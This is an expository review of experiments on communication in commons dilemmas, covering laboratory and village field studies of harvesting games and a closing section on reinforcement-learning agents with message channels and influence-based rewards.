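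But a plan cannot remove the temptation to cheat, which may be a bigger obstacle than the fear of being let down. In another experiment described by Caporael and colleagues, each member of a seven-person group could keep $5 or give it away, and everyone earned a $10 bonus if enough members gave. Under the ordinary rules, 51 percent gave. This rose only to 58 percent when the experimenters guaranteed givers a refund if the group fell short, but to 87 percent when they instead made sure that people who kept their $5 earned no more than givers if the group succeeded. If greed is the main obstacle, people who trust the others to follow the plan still need a reason to follow it themselves, and a promise can provide one.

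### Which explanations survive

Promises are the best-supported explanation for why talk works. People kept their promises even when strangers benefited, when their contribution hardly mattered and when nobody could find out whether they had. Cooperation between pairs also fell sharply when experimenters banned promises. The main reason for doubt is Ismayilov and Potters's result, though it comes from a trust game in which only one player had to be trustworthy.

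A shared plan ranks a close second. One person's proposal was enough to produce high contributions in Jena, and a plan also gives people something definite to promise. Social norms rank third, mainly because they are hard to test separately, but they may well be the reason that promises and proposals have any effect.

Judging each other's character matters in pairs, but its importance in larger groups is unknown. Group identity probably contributes less. People favoured their own group when they could, but feeling united was not enough to make them cooperate. The evidence for reduced social distance is weaker still. Seeing a stranger did not help, although the Namibian villagers did respond to ordinary conversation.

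In these experiments, better understanding ranks last among the explanations for why talk works. But almost all the experiments used prisoner's dilemmas, trust games or public-goods games, where the best plan is easy to see, so better understanding had little chance to help. Understanding and planning could matter much more to harvesters. Repeating the Amsterdam experiment with a harvesting game would help to settle this. If groups could discuss the best total harvest but not make promises, any improvement over silent groups would show how much they gain from working out a plan together.

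## Unequal users, larger groups and limited information

In the Indiana game, eight players had the same number of tokens and knew exactly how much the resource would pay them. In a real fishery, there may be hundreds of fishers, who own boats of very different sizes and have little idea what the others are catching. In 2002, Ostrom described the effects of group size and of differences between users as the two major theoretical puzzles that remained.

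### Dividing the harvest among unequal users

Identical users have an obvious way to share the best total harvest. In the Indiana game, they could invest equal amounts, invest equal percentages of their tokens, or make equal cuts from the selfish equilibrium, and under all three rules each user invests 4.5 tokens. When users are unequal, the three rules lead to different investments.

Hackett, Schlager and Walker (1994), in *The role of communication in resolving commons dilemmas*, studied unequal users by giving students different endowments. Buckley and colleagues, who compared the designs of many harvesting experiments, report that four players in each group had 8 tokens and four had 24. The best total investment was 56 tokens. At the equilibrium, the players with 8 tokens invest all of them and those with 24 invest 16 each, for a total of 96.

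These figures fit a surplus of 28 − 0.25X cents per token, where X is the group's total investment. By this formula, an agreement to invest 56 tokens raises the group's surplus from 384 to 784 cents, but the players still have to decide how to divide the tokens.

| Rule | Small user invests | Large user invests | Small user's surplus | Large user's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement (equilibrium) | 8 | 16 | 32 cents | 64 cents |
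| Equal amounts | 7 | 7 | 98 cents | 98 cents |
| Equal percentage cuts from equilibrium | 4.7 | 9.3 | 65 cents | 131 cents |
| Equal percentages of endowment | 3.5 | 10.5 | 49 cents | 147 cents |
| Equal cuts in tokens from equilibrium | 3 | 11 | 42 cents | 154 cents |

Everyone does better under any of these rules than without an agreement. But a small user earns 56 cents more with equal amounts than with equal cuts in tokens, while a large user earns 56 cents less. The average player gains only 50 cents from an agreement, so the choice of rule can matter as much to a player as whether the group agrees.

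People can defend each rule as fair. Equal amounts treat everyone alike, equal cuts in tokens require everyone to give up the same amount, and equal percentage cuts roughly double everyone's surplus. Schlager and Blomquist, in *Resolving Common Pool Resource Dilemmas and Heterogeneities Among Resource Users*, add that people who have invested heavily in equipment may want larger shares to reflect that investment. Even users who agree on proportional cuts may still argue over the size of the cut. According to *The Power and Limitations of Proportional Cutbacks in Common-Pool Resources*, when some users value the resource more than others, a range of proportional cutbacks improves on the selfish equilibrium.

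The rule also affects who is tempted to cheat. With equal amounts, a small user has one spare token and can gain 12 cents by investing it, while a large user can gain 136 cents by investing all 24 tokens. With equal cuts in tokens, a small user can gain 60 cents and a large user 104. The equal-amounts rule therefore depends mainly on the restraint of the large users, who benefit least from it.

Schlager and Blomquist describe a further difficulty for negotiators, who need to pool what they know to find the best plan but may get a larger share by withholding some of it. After an agreement, people may feel less guilty about breaking it if the victims are richer or belong to another group. A fisher whose quota is too small to keep a boat in business may feel forced to exceed it.

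### Does talk still work?

Hackett and colleagues ran three versions of their experiment. They assigned the endowments at random in one and auctioned them in another, and the players had complete information in both. In the third, they again assigned endowments at random, but the players had incomplete information and some knew more than others. The auction could affect what seems fair, since someone who paid for a large endowment has a stronger claim to use it than someone who received it by chance.

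Talk helped these groups, although standard theory predicts that they will earn 49 percent of the best surplus whether or not they talk. Wakamatsu and Managi (2020), in *Communication and heterogeneity in a commons dilemma*, list the experiment among several in which communication improved cooperation between unequal users. They also mention a 1999 public-goods experiment with some evidence that talk hindered cooperation when players differed in both endowments and payoffs.

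Groups whose members can talk to each other often choose equal earnings, even when that is not the simplest rule. In 2006, Charles Pavitt and colleagues paid members of the same group different rates, from 2 to 8 points, for each unit they harvested. These groups could make their own rules, which nobody enforced. They were more likely than groups with equal rates to choose a rule that gave everyone the same earnings, which meant that the members with the highest rates had to harvest the least.

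Such a rule can reduce the group's total earnings. In *Normative conflict and the limits of self governance*, players decided how much to contribute to their group, and could talk and reward one another. Groups of identical players achieved the best possible result. Almost all the unequal groups also agreed on a rule, but most either put equality ahead of total earnings or compromised between the two. This conflict arises when some people can make better use of the resource than others. The players in the worked example don't face it, because any division of the 56 tokens earns the group the same amount.

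Unequal users may also find it harder to agree. When Margreiter, Sutter and Dittrich (2005) let players vote on proposals for how much each person should harvest, groups were much more likely to accept a proposal if everyone had the same harvesting costs.

Inequality can change people's behaviour before they start negotiating. *Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games* (2026) reports an experiment in which 64 students played the Indiana game in silence. When four players in a group had 10 tokens and the other four had 25, the equilibrium investment was still 8 tokens each. But players with 25 tokens invested more than 8 on average, and those with 10 invested less. Players with 25 tokens invested less when everyone in their group had 25, so the large endowment alone did not explain their behaviour.

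When the large users invested more, their own earnings fell slightly and those of the small users fell by 13 percent. The large users may have felt entitled to more or wanted to stay ahead, but the experiment did not test either explanation. Someone who wants to stay ahead may reject an equal split even if it would pay more than having no agreement.

### Upstream and downstream users

People who share a river or canal may be unequal because some of them reach the water first. In a common laboratory version, players take turns requesting units from a shared pool, and nobody gets anything if the requests add up to more than the pool contains. In all nine experiments of this general kind, earlier players took more than later ones. The order affected how players divided the pool more than how much they requested in total.

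Players at the end of the line still have some power, because they can ruin everyone's harvest by asking for too much. Suleiman, Rapoport and Budescu (1996) found that this threat made shares more equal when players kept the same positions for several rounds. In irrigation experiments, players first contribute to shared infrastructure, and upstream players tend to leave enough water to keep downstream players contributing. Wakamatsu and Managi note that communication also improved cooperation in one of these experiments (Janssen, Anderies and Joshi, 2011).

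Downstream users had no such power in Wakamatsu and Managi's own experiment. They recruited 176 students at Kyushu University in Japan and put most of them in groups of eight, with four upstream and four downstream. Each player had 14 tokens. Every token invested upstream reduced the return downstream, but downstream users could not affect upstream users' earnings. After eight silent rounds, most groups could communicate before each decision.

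In the rounds without chat, upstream users invested 70 percent of their tokens. Players in similar groups with nobody downstream invested 72 percent, so knowing that they were harming others made no detectable difference to how much upstream users invested. Upstream users cut back to 63 percent when they could chat among themselves. When all eight players could chat, upstream users invested 58 percent, and downstream users increased their investment from 31 to 35 percent.

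These results are less certain than they look. When Wakamatsu and Managi allowed for changes in the sessions without communication, the eight-player chat had a weakly significant effect on upstream users, and only when they excluded the final rounds. The group's total earnings did not rise significantly.

The upstream users may not have cut back for the sake of the people downstream either. At 58 percent, the four of them together invested about 32 tokens, still more than the 25 that the payoff function implies would have earned the most for themselves. Self-interest could therefore explain the whole reduction.

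Other groups could only choose between ready-made messages. When downstream users could send these messages upstream, they chose the one asking for less investment 68 percent of the time, but upstream investment did not fall significantly. Upstream users cut back somewhat after receiving more of these requests, although this result is from only four groups and again excludes the final rounds. Like players who can exchange only numbers, the downstream users could not propose a plan or offer anything in return.

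### Larger groups

Balliet's review of communication experiments found that talk increased cooperation more in larger groups than in smaller ones. Larger groups might be expected to find agreements harder to reach and keep, because more people have to agree and it is harder to work out who has cheated. One possible reason for the finding is that larger groups have more to gain from cooperating, since selfish play wastes a larger share of the surplus as the number of users grows.

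However, the "larger" groups in harvesting experiments are still small. Those that Buckley and colleagues compared had 4 to 12 members. Among groups this small, size seems to matter little. Allison and Messick (1985) found that groups of three kept a resource going longer than groups of six, but five of the seven harvesting experiments that varied group size found no significant effect. Pavitt and Broomell (2016) let groups of three to eight talk between rounds and found that size was not related to how long the resource lasted or how much the players earned. These experiments provide little evidence about a fishery with 300 boats, whose owners could not all speak at one meeting and might not know one another.

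A large group may not need everyone to cooperate. Buckley and colleagues analysed a game with 12 players, each with 28 tokens, in which the best total investment is 156 tokens. If eight players agree to invest 13 tokens each and the other four invest all 28, the group still earns 85 percent of the best possible surplus. Each of the eight cooperators earns about twice as much surplus as at the selfish equilibrium. But each of the four outsiders earns about twice as much as a cooperator, so the cooperators might not tolerate this for long.

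Partial agreements work much less well when outsiders have a lot of spare capacity. Buckley and colleagues calculate that the best stable partial agreement in the Indiana game would earn 95 percent of the maximum with 10 tokens but only 48 percent with 25, because outsiders with 25 tokens can take most of what the others leave behind. This fits Schmitt and colleagues' earlier finding that agreements held up better when outsiders could not invest freely.

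Large groups could also split into smaller groups for discussion, but this can backfire if the smaller groups have competing interests, as the catch-sharing teams did in *Shut Up and Fish*.

### Harvesters who cannot see one another

An agreement is easier to trust if people can check that the others are keeping it. Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, tested this using the game in which five students collect regrowing tokens on a shared grid. In nine groups, players saw the whole grid and everyone's running total. In another 13, they saw only what was within six cells of their own figure. Each group played half its periods after a text chat and half without one.

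Janssen expected the limited view to make no difference once players could talk. If talk works by creating a group identity or leading people to make commitments, it should not matter how much of the grid they can see.

In the first period, groups with a limited view collected more tokens, though the difference was only weakly significant. Janssen suggests that players who could see everything soon noticed when someone was harvesting fast and sped up too. The advantage did not last, as harvests in later silent periods fell faster in the groups with a limited view.

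Chat helped groups with either a full or a limited view, but those with a full view kept more tokens growing on the grid. The difference was clearer after the chat ended, when groups with a full view kept the resource at about the same level, while those with a limited view let it fall significantly lower. This may explain why agreements in the earlier experiment by Janssen and colleagues lasted after communication ended, since those players could also see everyone. Each condition had only four to seven groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

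Outside the laboratory, people can choose rules that are easy to check. Janssen gives the examples of lobster fishers in Maine, who keep to permanent spots in a bay, and farmers who take irrigation water at set times. In some Alpine villages, people cut an agreed number of trees together on a set date, stack the timber in roughly equal piles and assign the piles to households at random. Anyone who cuts a tree on another day is breaking the rule, even if nobody knows how much they took. The random draw also avoids arguments over who gets the best pile.

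A good limit is harder to choose when people do not know how much the resource can provide. Roch and Samuelson (1997) told some players that a resource would grow by 24 to 26 percent and others that it would grow by 2 to 48 percent. The average was the same, but players harvested more when the range was wider. Players also took too much in sixteen experiments where the size of the resource was uncertain. But they took less in two experiments where they did not know how many others were harvesting.

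Talking can help even when overuse could permanently destroy the resource. In 1996, Müller and Vickers repeated Walker and Gardner's experiment with such a resource. Silent groups again failed to protect it reliably, but players did better when they could talk.

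## Field experiments with people who live from the resource

Since the late 1990s, researchers have run harvesting games in villages where people share a forest or fishery. Unlike most students in a laboratory, these players know from experience what overuse does. They also know one another and will remain neighbours after the game, so they bring trust, grudges and habits of sharing that an experimenter could not create in a two-hour session.

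Experimenters give up some control when they work in the field. Villagers given the same payoff table may still think about things it leaves out, such as who will be angry with them tomorrow. Researchers can assign groups to treatments at random, but they cannot assign people to villages, so a difference between two villages could have many causes. They sometimes also have to adapt the game to the players. *Centralized and Decentralized Management of Local Common Pool Resources* (Velez, Murphy and Stranlund, 2006) describes a harvesting game in Colombian fishing communities in which players chose from one to nine units rather than zero to eight, because a catch of zero was hard to explain to people who depend on fishing.

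### The firewood game

One of the first of these experiments, reported in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999), compared letting participants talk to each other with imposing a rule from outside. The 112 participants came from three rural areas of Colombia, and most had lived in the same village for most of their lives. Cutting trees made the drinking water worse in two of the areas, and cutting mangroves harmed the fish in the third, on the Pacific coast.

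The game copied this problem. In each round, eight players privately chose how many months of the year, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood. More time in the forest earned a player more, but it also eroded soil and lowered water quality for everyone. The group did best if each player spent one month in the forest, which earned each 645 pesos a round. At the Nash equilibrium, everyone spent six months there and earned 155. Players took home 7,884 pesos on average, a little more than a day's minimum wage.

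If everyone else kept to one month, a player who switched to eight gained 246 pesos, for a total of 891, and cost each of the others 62. That gain was about half of what each player gained when the group moved from the equilibrium to the optimum. In the Indiana game, the gain from a breach was at least one and a half times the gain from moving to the optimum, so the villagers were less tempted than the students.

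All 14 groups first played at least eight rounds in silence. Nine groups could then talk for three minutes before each round. The other five stayed silent but were given a new rule limiting each player to one month. After each round, the experimenter rolled a die and, on an even number, drew one of the eight players for inspection, so each player had a one in sixteen chance of being inspected. The fine was 100 pesos for every month over the limit, which meant that an extra month cost a player only about 6 pesos on average. Cardenas and colleagues made enforcement deliberately weak because they thought it usually was in places like these. Standard theory still predicts that the rule will help a little, lowering the equilibrium from six months to five.

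| | Last three silent rounds | First three rounds after the change | Last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in the forest, groups that talked | 4.40 | 3.70 | 3.54 |
| Months in the forest, groups with the rule | 4.13 | 2.60 | 4.13 |
| Earnings per round, groups that talked | 369 pesos | 455 pesos | 470 pesos |
| Earnings per round, groups with the rule | 403 pesos | 537 pesos | 366 pesos |

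The rule worked better than talk at first. In the first round after the experimenters announced it, the average time in the forest fell below two months. But players soon learned how rarely anyone paid a fine, and by the end they were spending as much time there as they had before the rule. Talk had a smaller but lasting effect. The groups that talked still spent far more than one month in the forest, but unlike the groups under the rule, they had not been told that one month was best.

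### Did the fine weaken self-restraint?

Cardenas and colleagues argue that the rule not only failed but also crowded out the players' concern for one another, so that an outside incentive replaced a motive people already had. They compare this with a study in which Swiss residents were about twice as willing to accept nuclear waste in their community without an offer of compensation as with one. A villager who takes less for the neighbours' sake may, once there is a fine, start to treat the decision as a gamble on whether they will be inspected.

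Cardenas and colleagues measured restraint by comparing each player's choice with the one that would have earned that player the most, given what the others did. If seven players each spend two months in the forest, the eighth earns the most by spending eight months there. Choosing three months instead costs that player 124 pesos and earns each of the others 71 pesos more, so the researchers count the five-month difference as concern for the group.

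Players in the rule groups chose 3.53 months less than their selfish best choice at the end of the silent rounds, but only 1.66 months less at the end of the game. In the groups that talked, the gap grew from 3.19 to 4.37 months.

Part of the drop in the rule groups comes from how restraint is calculated, because the expected fine makes firewood less profitable and so lowers the selfish best choice. When the other players average 4.13 months each, that choice is eight months in the payoff tables without the rule and seven with it. A player who ignored the rule would therefore seem to show one month less restraint. Earnings also fell from 403 to 366 pesos, a weakly significant difference, but at these harvests the fines alone would account for about 20 of the 37 pesos.

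The groups' separate results are better evidence. One of the five groups kept to the rule almost perfectly and earned 641 pesos a round at the end. Earnings in the other four fell from 373 pesos to 296, and fines explain only about a third of that drop. These four groups probably ended up taking more than they had before the rule. But leaving out the one group that did well makes the rule look worse, and no group played all the rounds in silence to show what would have happened without any change. The experiment gives good evidence that a weakly enforced rule soon stops working, but only suggestive evidence that it destroys restraint.

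### Adding a rule to talk

Velez and colleagues let some groups talk while under a government quota, because real communities keep talking when a quota is set. They recruited 300 people, 100 in each of three Colombian fishing regions, and put them in groups of five. As in the firewood game, the best harvest for the group was one unit each, and the equilibrium was six. After ten silent rounds, each group played ten more with talk, a quota of one unit each, or both. Under the quota, each player had a 10 percent chance of being inspected each round. The fine per extra unit was either 27 pesos, too small to change the equilibrium, or 165 pesos, enough to lower it to five.

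In the silent rounds, players in all three regions harvested about 4.84 units. The table gives the estimated reduction from that level.

| Second ten rounds | Caribbean coast | Magdalena River | Pacific coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | 1.82 | 2.28 | 0.98 |
| Quota with small fine | 0.69 | 1.88 | 3.47 |
| Quota with larger fine | 1.61 | 2.12 | 2.05 |
| Talk and small fine | 3.28 | 1.54 | 2.81 |
| Talk and larger fine | 1.17 | 2.63 | 2.83 |

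Every treatment reduced harvests in every region, even the fine that in theory was too small to matter. This may be consistent with the firewood experiment, where the rule's effect faded but average harvests over all rounds still fell from 4.32 to 3.40 months. Velez and colleagues report only ten-round averages, which could hide a similar fade.

Adding a quota to talk reduced harvests more than talk alone in three of the six cases, made no significant difference in one, and reduced them less in two. Those two were the larger fine on the Caribbean coast, where the difference was only weakly significant, and the small fine on the Magdalena. All of these comparisons are less certain than they appear, because each cell of the table had only four groups and the statistical model allowed for differences between individuals but not for people in the same group influencing one another. Averaged over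 the three regions, talk reduced harvests by 1.7 units, quotas alone by about 2, and the combinations by 2.2 to 2.5. Crowding out is therefore possible, but it was not the usual result.

The regions differ in ways that might explain the pattern. On the Pacific coast, the national fisheries authority is relatively active, and the fishers generally agreed that their shrimp fishery needed regulation. Quotas worked well there, and talk had little effect. On the Magdalena, the authority has little presence, and a local fishers' association makes and enforces its own rules for a nearby lake. Talk alone worked about as well there as anything else. People may respond best to the kind of control they already know, although three regions are too few to test this.

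Other field results are also mixed. *Long and short term determinants of water user cooperation* reports an experiment in which outside regulation reduced cooperation among irrigation farmers in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, while face-to-face communication increased it. But when Moros, Vélez and colleagues (2022) paid Colombian farmers to conserve and then stopped, the farmers contributed at least as much as they had before the payments. This is evidence against lasting damage to cooperation from rewards, which people may resent less than fines.

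### Voting for somebody else's rule

If people resist rules because outsiders impose them, letting them vote on the rules should help. In *Breaking the elected rules in a field experiment on forestry resources*, Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues (2013) tested this in three villages in Colombia and three in Thailand, and later with students in Bogotá and Bangkok. Groups of five shared a forest of 100 trees. Each player could cut up to five trees per round, and one new tree grew for every ten left standing, up to the original 100. A group that cut as fast as possible used up the forest in five rounds and harvested 115 trees, while the best plan yielded 165 trees over ten rounds.

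The players never talked. After ten rounds, they voted for one of three rules and started again with a full forest. Of the 24 village groups, 19 chose a rota that let two players cut trees in each round. Anyone who cut five trees out of turn had a one in six chance of being inspected and losing those five trees plus three more. The expected penalty was about 1.3 trees.

The forest lasted longer under the rules, with an average of 50 trees instead of 35, but players often broke the rules. Colombian villagers harvested 70 to 83 percent of the time when the rules forbade it, compared with 43 to 65 percent for Thai villagers and just under half for students in both countries. Villagers who trusted their neighbours more were more likely to break the rota in Colombia but less likely to in Thailand.

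Janssen and colleagues went back a year later to ask why. The villagers had chosen the rule from a list that outsiders had written. In the Colombian forestry village, where people own the land collectively and make their own rules, they saw nothing wrong with ignoring other people's rules. Villagers who trusted each other could expect the others not to mind if they broke this one. This explanation fits the lower figure for students in Bogotá, who had no such history with regulators, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results.

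The players also had a simpler reason to cheat. A group that followed its rule for all ten rounds would have earned only 100 trees, and the groups had just earned 125 on average without a rule. The rules protected the forest, but trees left at the end of the game were worth nothing to the players.

Janssen and colleagues do not consider this crowding out, because many players ignored the rules from the first round. In the firewood game, by contrast, most players obeyed at first and stopped later. Janssen's players also had no chance to discuss the rules, as the Indiana groups did before adopting their own fines, and discussion is the main advantage of making rules together.

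### Wealth outside the game

Villagers enter an experiment already unequal, even if the game treats them identically. *Real Wealth and Experimental Cooperation* (Cárdenas, 2000) compares the choices of ten Colombian groups with data on the players' households. The groups differed widely in how much they cooperated once they could talk, and the players' real wealth and occupation explained part of the variation. People cooperated more after talking if they were poorer, if their work depended on a shared resource, and if they were socially closer to the other seven players.

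Cárdenas suspects that differences in wealth make it harder for people to trust one another, which makes communication less effective. This is plausible, but the experimenter could not vary wealth, and richer villagers may also depend less on the forest or have cared less about the money in the game. With only ten groups, it is hard to separate these explanations. The result about social closeness also differs from Hoenow and Pourviseh's result in Namibia, where talking mainly helped people who were not already close. Close players there may have been cooperating before they talked, which left less room for improvement.

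### Restraint before anyone speaks

In some villages, people limit their harvest without any discussion during the game. Ghate, Ghate and Ostrom (2013), in *Cultural norms, cooperation, and communication*, ran almost the same forest game in eight indigenous communities in Maharashtra, India. One group of five men in each village played ten rounds in silence, then ten in which they could talk. A group could cut nine trees each round without shrinking the forest.

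The silent groups in India cut 70 trees on average over ten rounds and left 85 standing. In Colombia and Thailand, silent groups had cut 125 and left about four. Low stakes cannot explain the Indian result, because each tree was worth 10 rupees and a day's farm work paid about 40. If everyone had cut as fast as possible, each man would have earned 230 rupees, nearly six days' wages, but the men earned 140 on average.

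Some of the men seem to have treated the paper trees almost as real ones. Four of them cut two trees or fewer in the whole silent game. They would stand in front of the box where players put their harvest, make a sign of respect and walk away. In one village, one player took 33 trees while three of the others took none, one and seven. Those three did not change their behaviour in response, whereas conditional cooperators would have started to take more.

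Talking made harvests in these villages more equal but did not significantly reduce them. The average fell from 70 trees to 58. In the village that had cut the most, the total fell from 125 to 63, while in the one that had cut the least it rose from 29 to 70. In another village, all five men took exactly ten trees each. The men usually agreed on a plan in the first round and kept to it. One leader used the discussion to scold a young science graduate for taking no trees, telling him that educated people were too lazy to fetch firewood, and the graduate replied with a lecture on carbon and rainfall.

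Some of this levelling would have happened by chance, because people with extreme harvests in one game tend to be closer to average in the next. But the spread among all 40 players fell by more than half, which chance alone would not have caused. The order of the games might have contributed, since every group first played ten rounds in silence, which gave it practice before it could talk.

Ghate and colleagues attribute the early restraint to norms about the forest that these communities already shared. If they are right, talk is one way to reach a common understanding, and people who already have one may not need to talk. Bicchieri's account of social norms leads to the same expectation, since discussion can only bring to mind a norm that people are not already thinking of. An experiment can therefore find little effect of talk in a community that cooperates very well.

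However, the experiment does not establish that norms were the cause. Ghate and colleagues did not test non-indigenous villages for comparison. They tried to include people such as the village head or the president of the forest committee, and they paid everyone openly, so a player's neighbours and perhaps his leaders would have known if he was greedy. The men also did not know how many rounds the first game would last, which gave them a reason to keep the forest standing.

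Some of this restraint may not count as success. The groups that talked could have cut 90 trees without harming the forest, but they cut 58. They earned a smaller share of the possible total than groups that destroy the forest in five rounds. But real forests provide water, shade and places of worship as well as wood, and people who value those things may sensibly leave more trees than would maximize their earnings in the game.

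### From the game to the real resource

Field experiments would be more useful if behaviour in the game predicted what people do in their own forests and fisheries, but the evidence for this is divided. Janssen and colleagues cite studies on both sides. In Ethiopia, Rustagi and colleagues (2010) found that the types of cooperators an experiment identified in each community helped to explain how well its forest was doing. In Sierra Leone, Voors and colleagues (2012) found no correlation between cooperation in an experiment and what people reported doing in real life. The Ethiopian result is more persuasive for shared resources because it is based on the condition of actual forests instead of survey answers. But a forest's condition also depends on things its users do not control. Ghate and colleagues wanted to make the same comparison in India but could not, because the government owned the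 forests and contractors had stripped some of them decades earlier.

Experience with a resource also made little difference to how people played when they could not talk. In those rounds in Colombia and Thailand, Janssen's team found no significant difference between villagers who worked in forests, other villagers and city students. Differences appeared once there was a rule to obey, and in the Colombian fishing regions they appeared once people could talk or faced a quota. Experiments with students may therefore be a reasonable guide to how people behave when they decide alone, but a poor guide to how a particular village will respond to rules or communication.

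## Reinforcement learners with message channels

Unlike the people in these experiments, reinforcement learners start without a language or any experience of promises. So far, those rewarded only for their own results have mostly failed to use messages to avoid overharvesting unless researchers changed the reward or made the agreements binding.

### How a channel works, and why it tends to stay empty

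A neural network controls each agent. It takes the agent's observations as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. The agent picks an action according to these probabilities and receives a reward. The training algorithm then raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected.

Researchers add a message channel by giving the network a second output that chooses a symbol. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) did this with groups of five agents in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent sends one symbol at every step of the game, and the others receive it as part of their input at the next step. The symbols are cheap talk and have no meaning at the start of training.

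Untrained agents send symbols more or less at random. Random symbols do not help a listener earn more, so training teaches it to ignore them. Once listeners ignore the symbols, a sender earns the same on average whichever one it sends, so training cannot improve its choice. The agents end up in something like a babbling equilibrium without reasoning about anyone's motives.

It also matters that all the agents are learning at once. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learner can treat the other agents as part of a fixed environment only if their behaviour does not change. By the time a listener has begun to connect a symbol with an action, the sender may be using the symbol differently.

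Selfish rewards make informative messages even harder to sustain. Suppose that, by chance, some agents in a fishery start to fish less when they receive symbol 3. Every sender earns more when the others fish less, so training makes senders use symbol 3 more often, regardless of how much they are about to catch. The symbol soon reveals nothing about anyone's plans, and listeners that still respond to it catch less than those that don't.

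Even agents with a common goal can fail to start communicating if sending a message means giving up something useful. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) models a speaker who can either signal or do something else worth u, and the pair earns 1 if the listener picks the right option. Suppose there are two options and u is 0.3. A pair that never signals earns 0.8 on average, 0.3 from the speaker's other activity and 0.5 from the listener's guesses. A pair that always signals earns 1 if the listener is always right, but only 0.6 if the listener is right 60 percent of the time. Always signalling is better than never signalling only when accuracy is above 80 percent, so the pair cannot get there by small improvements that each bring a reward.

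Agents avoid this trap when the message is a second output that they can send while harvesting. They would face it again if they had to stop harvesting to send a message, like the students who could type only during the harvest.

### Bargaining with and without fixed meanings

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested selfish and cooperative learners in the same game. Two agents divided a pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. Each agent was given its own value for each kind of item, between 0 and 10 points, but not its partner's values. The agents took turns choosing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest one. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

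The game lasted a random number of turns between 4 and 10. When it always lasted 10, the first agent could wait until its last turn and then make a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept.

Some pairs of agents could see each other's proposed divisions, some could only send each other strings of meaningless symbols, some could do both, and some could do neither. Self-interested agents earned the value of their own items, while "prosocial" agents each earned the pair's total.

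Self-interested agents that could send both symbols and visible proposals achieved 87 percent of the best joint score, and those with only visible proposals did about as well. They started with large demands and then compromised. Agents with only symbols achieved 75 percent, no better than the 77 percent with no communication. One agent or the other took everything, apparently at random, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol.

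Prosocial agents did best with symbols, achieving 99 percent of the best joint score, compared with 95 percent without communication and 93 percent with proposals alone. Cao and colleagues then trained a separate network to infer from the messages what each agent valued. Guessing without the messages was right 20 percent of the time. With messages between self-interested agents, accuracy rose to only 21 percent for the agent that went first and 25 percent for the second. For prosocial agents, the figures were 26 and 81 percent, so the second agent had learned to reveal its values and the first to use them in choosing a division.

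The proposals that selfish agents used to negotiate had a fixed meaning and were also binding, because accepting one put it into effect. The experiment did not separate these properties, so it does not show whether a shared language would be enough. It also tested the symbols under unusually hard conditions. An agent whose proposal was hidden could claim everything without its partner noticing, and the partner had nothing to gain by refusing, since both got nothing without a deal. The agents did not remember earlier games, so they could not punish a partner that had misled them. Cao and colleagues suspected that repeating the game would make honest messages more worthwhile.

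The prosocial agents had no social dilemma. If each player in the Indiana game earned the whole group's surplus, nobody would gain by pushing the total above 36 tokens. The agents still had to pool what they knew, but they had no reason to lie.

Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. Cao and colleagues trained one self-interested agent with ten partners, five of them prosocial. When it could identify each partner, it collected nearly everything it valued in its games with the prosocial ones. A single selfish newcomer could exploit a fishery made up of such agents.

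In a slightly modified version of the negotiation game, competing agents learn to communicate, but only when both benefit. This is encouraging for shared resources because rival fishers all lose if the stock collapses, although they still disagree about who should catch less.

### Testing whether anyone is listening

When an agent's only task is to describe an object to a partner, success shows that they are communicating. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains that agents in more complex environments may succeed for other reasons, so researchers need to check whether the messages have any effect.

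Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish between positive signalling, in which messages are related to what the sender sees or does, and positive listening, in which they change what the receiver does. A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Here p(a, m) is how often an agent sends message m and then takes action a, and the sum covers every combination of message and action. The measure is 0 if messages and actions are unrelated. If an agent takes two actions equally often and its messages always reveal which one it will take, the measure is about 0.69.

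Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which both could see the payoffs. When the payoffs stayed the same, the agents never learned to communicate, because each could adapt directly to the other's habits and messages added little information. The Indiana game also has fixed payoffs, so learners might find messages redundant there too.

When the payoffs changed at random every round, the messages did begin to match the senders' actions, and speaker consistency reached 0.202 in games with two actions. Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before it reached the other agent. Speaker consistency was nearly the same, at 0.198.

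This happened because the same internal layers fed both the action and message outputs. As training sorted situations by the best action, it also sorted the messages. With a separate network for messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

A better test changes only the message and measures how much the receiver's action probabilities change. Lowe and colleagues call this measure the causal influence of communication. Changing the message made almost no difference in 89 percent of the games with two actions and 99.9 percent of those with eight.

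Comparing agents trained with a message channel to agents trained without one is a more reliable test of whether messages help than cutting off the messages after training. A neural network can fail when its input differs from what it saw in training, so the agents' scores may drop even if the messages never contained anything useful.

*Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, defines listening more broadly, to include an agent that processes a message and then rejects it. A fisher who hears a promise and doesn't believe it has certainly listened. But the causal test is more useful for managing a shared resource, because what matters there is the effect on harvests.

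### Rewarding agents for influence

If channels fail because nobody listens, one remedy is to reward senders for getting a response. Jaques and colleagues tried this in two games in which agents moved around a grid and earned a point for every apple they collected. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and may not return if agents pick them too quickly. This resembles the students' token game. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river instead of collecting apples. In both games, agents could also give up one point to fine another agent 50.

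Each agent's reward combined the apples it collected, e, with its influence on the others, c:

r = αe + βc

The weights α and β set how much each part counts. With a message channel, the influence of agent k is

c = Σ D[p(aⱼ | mₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)], summed over every other agent j.

The first term inside the brackets is the set of probabilities for j's next action, given j's observation sⱼ and the message mₖ that k actually sent. The second is the average of those probabilities over all the messages k might have sent. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

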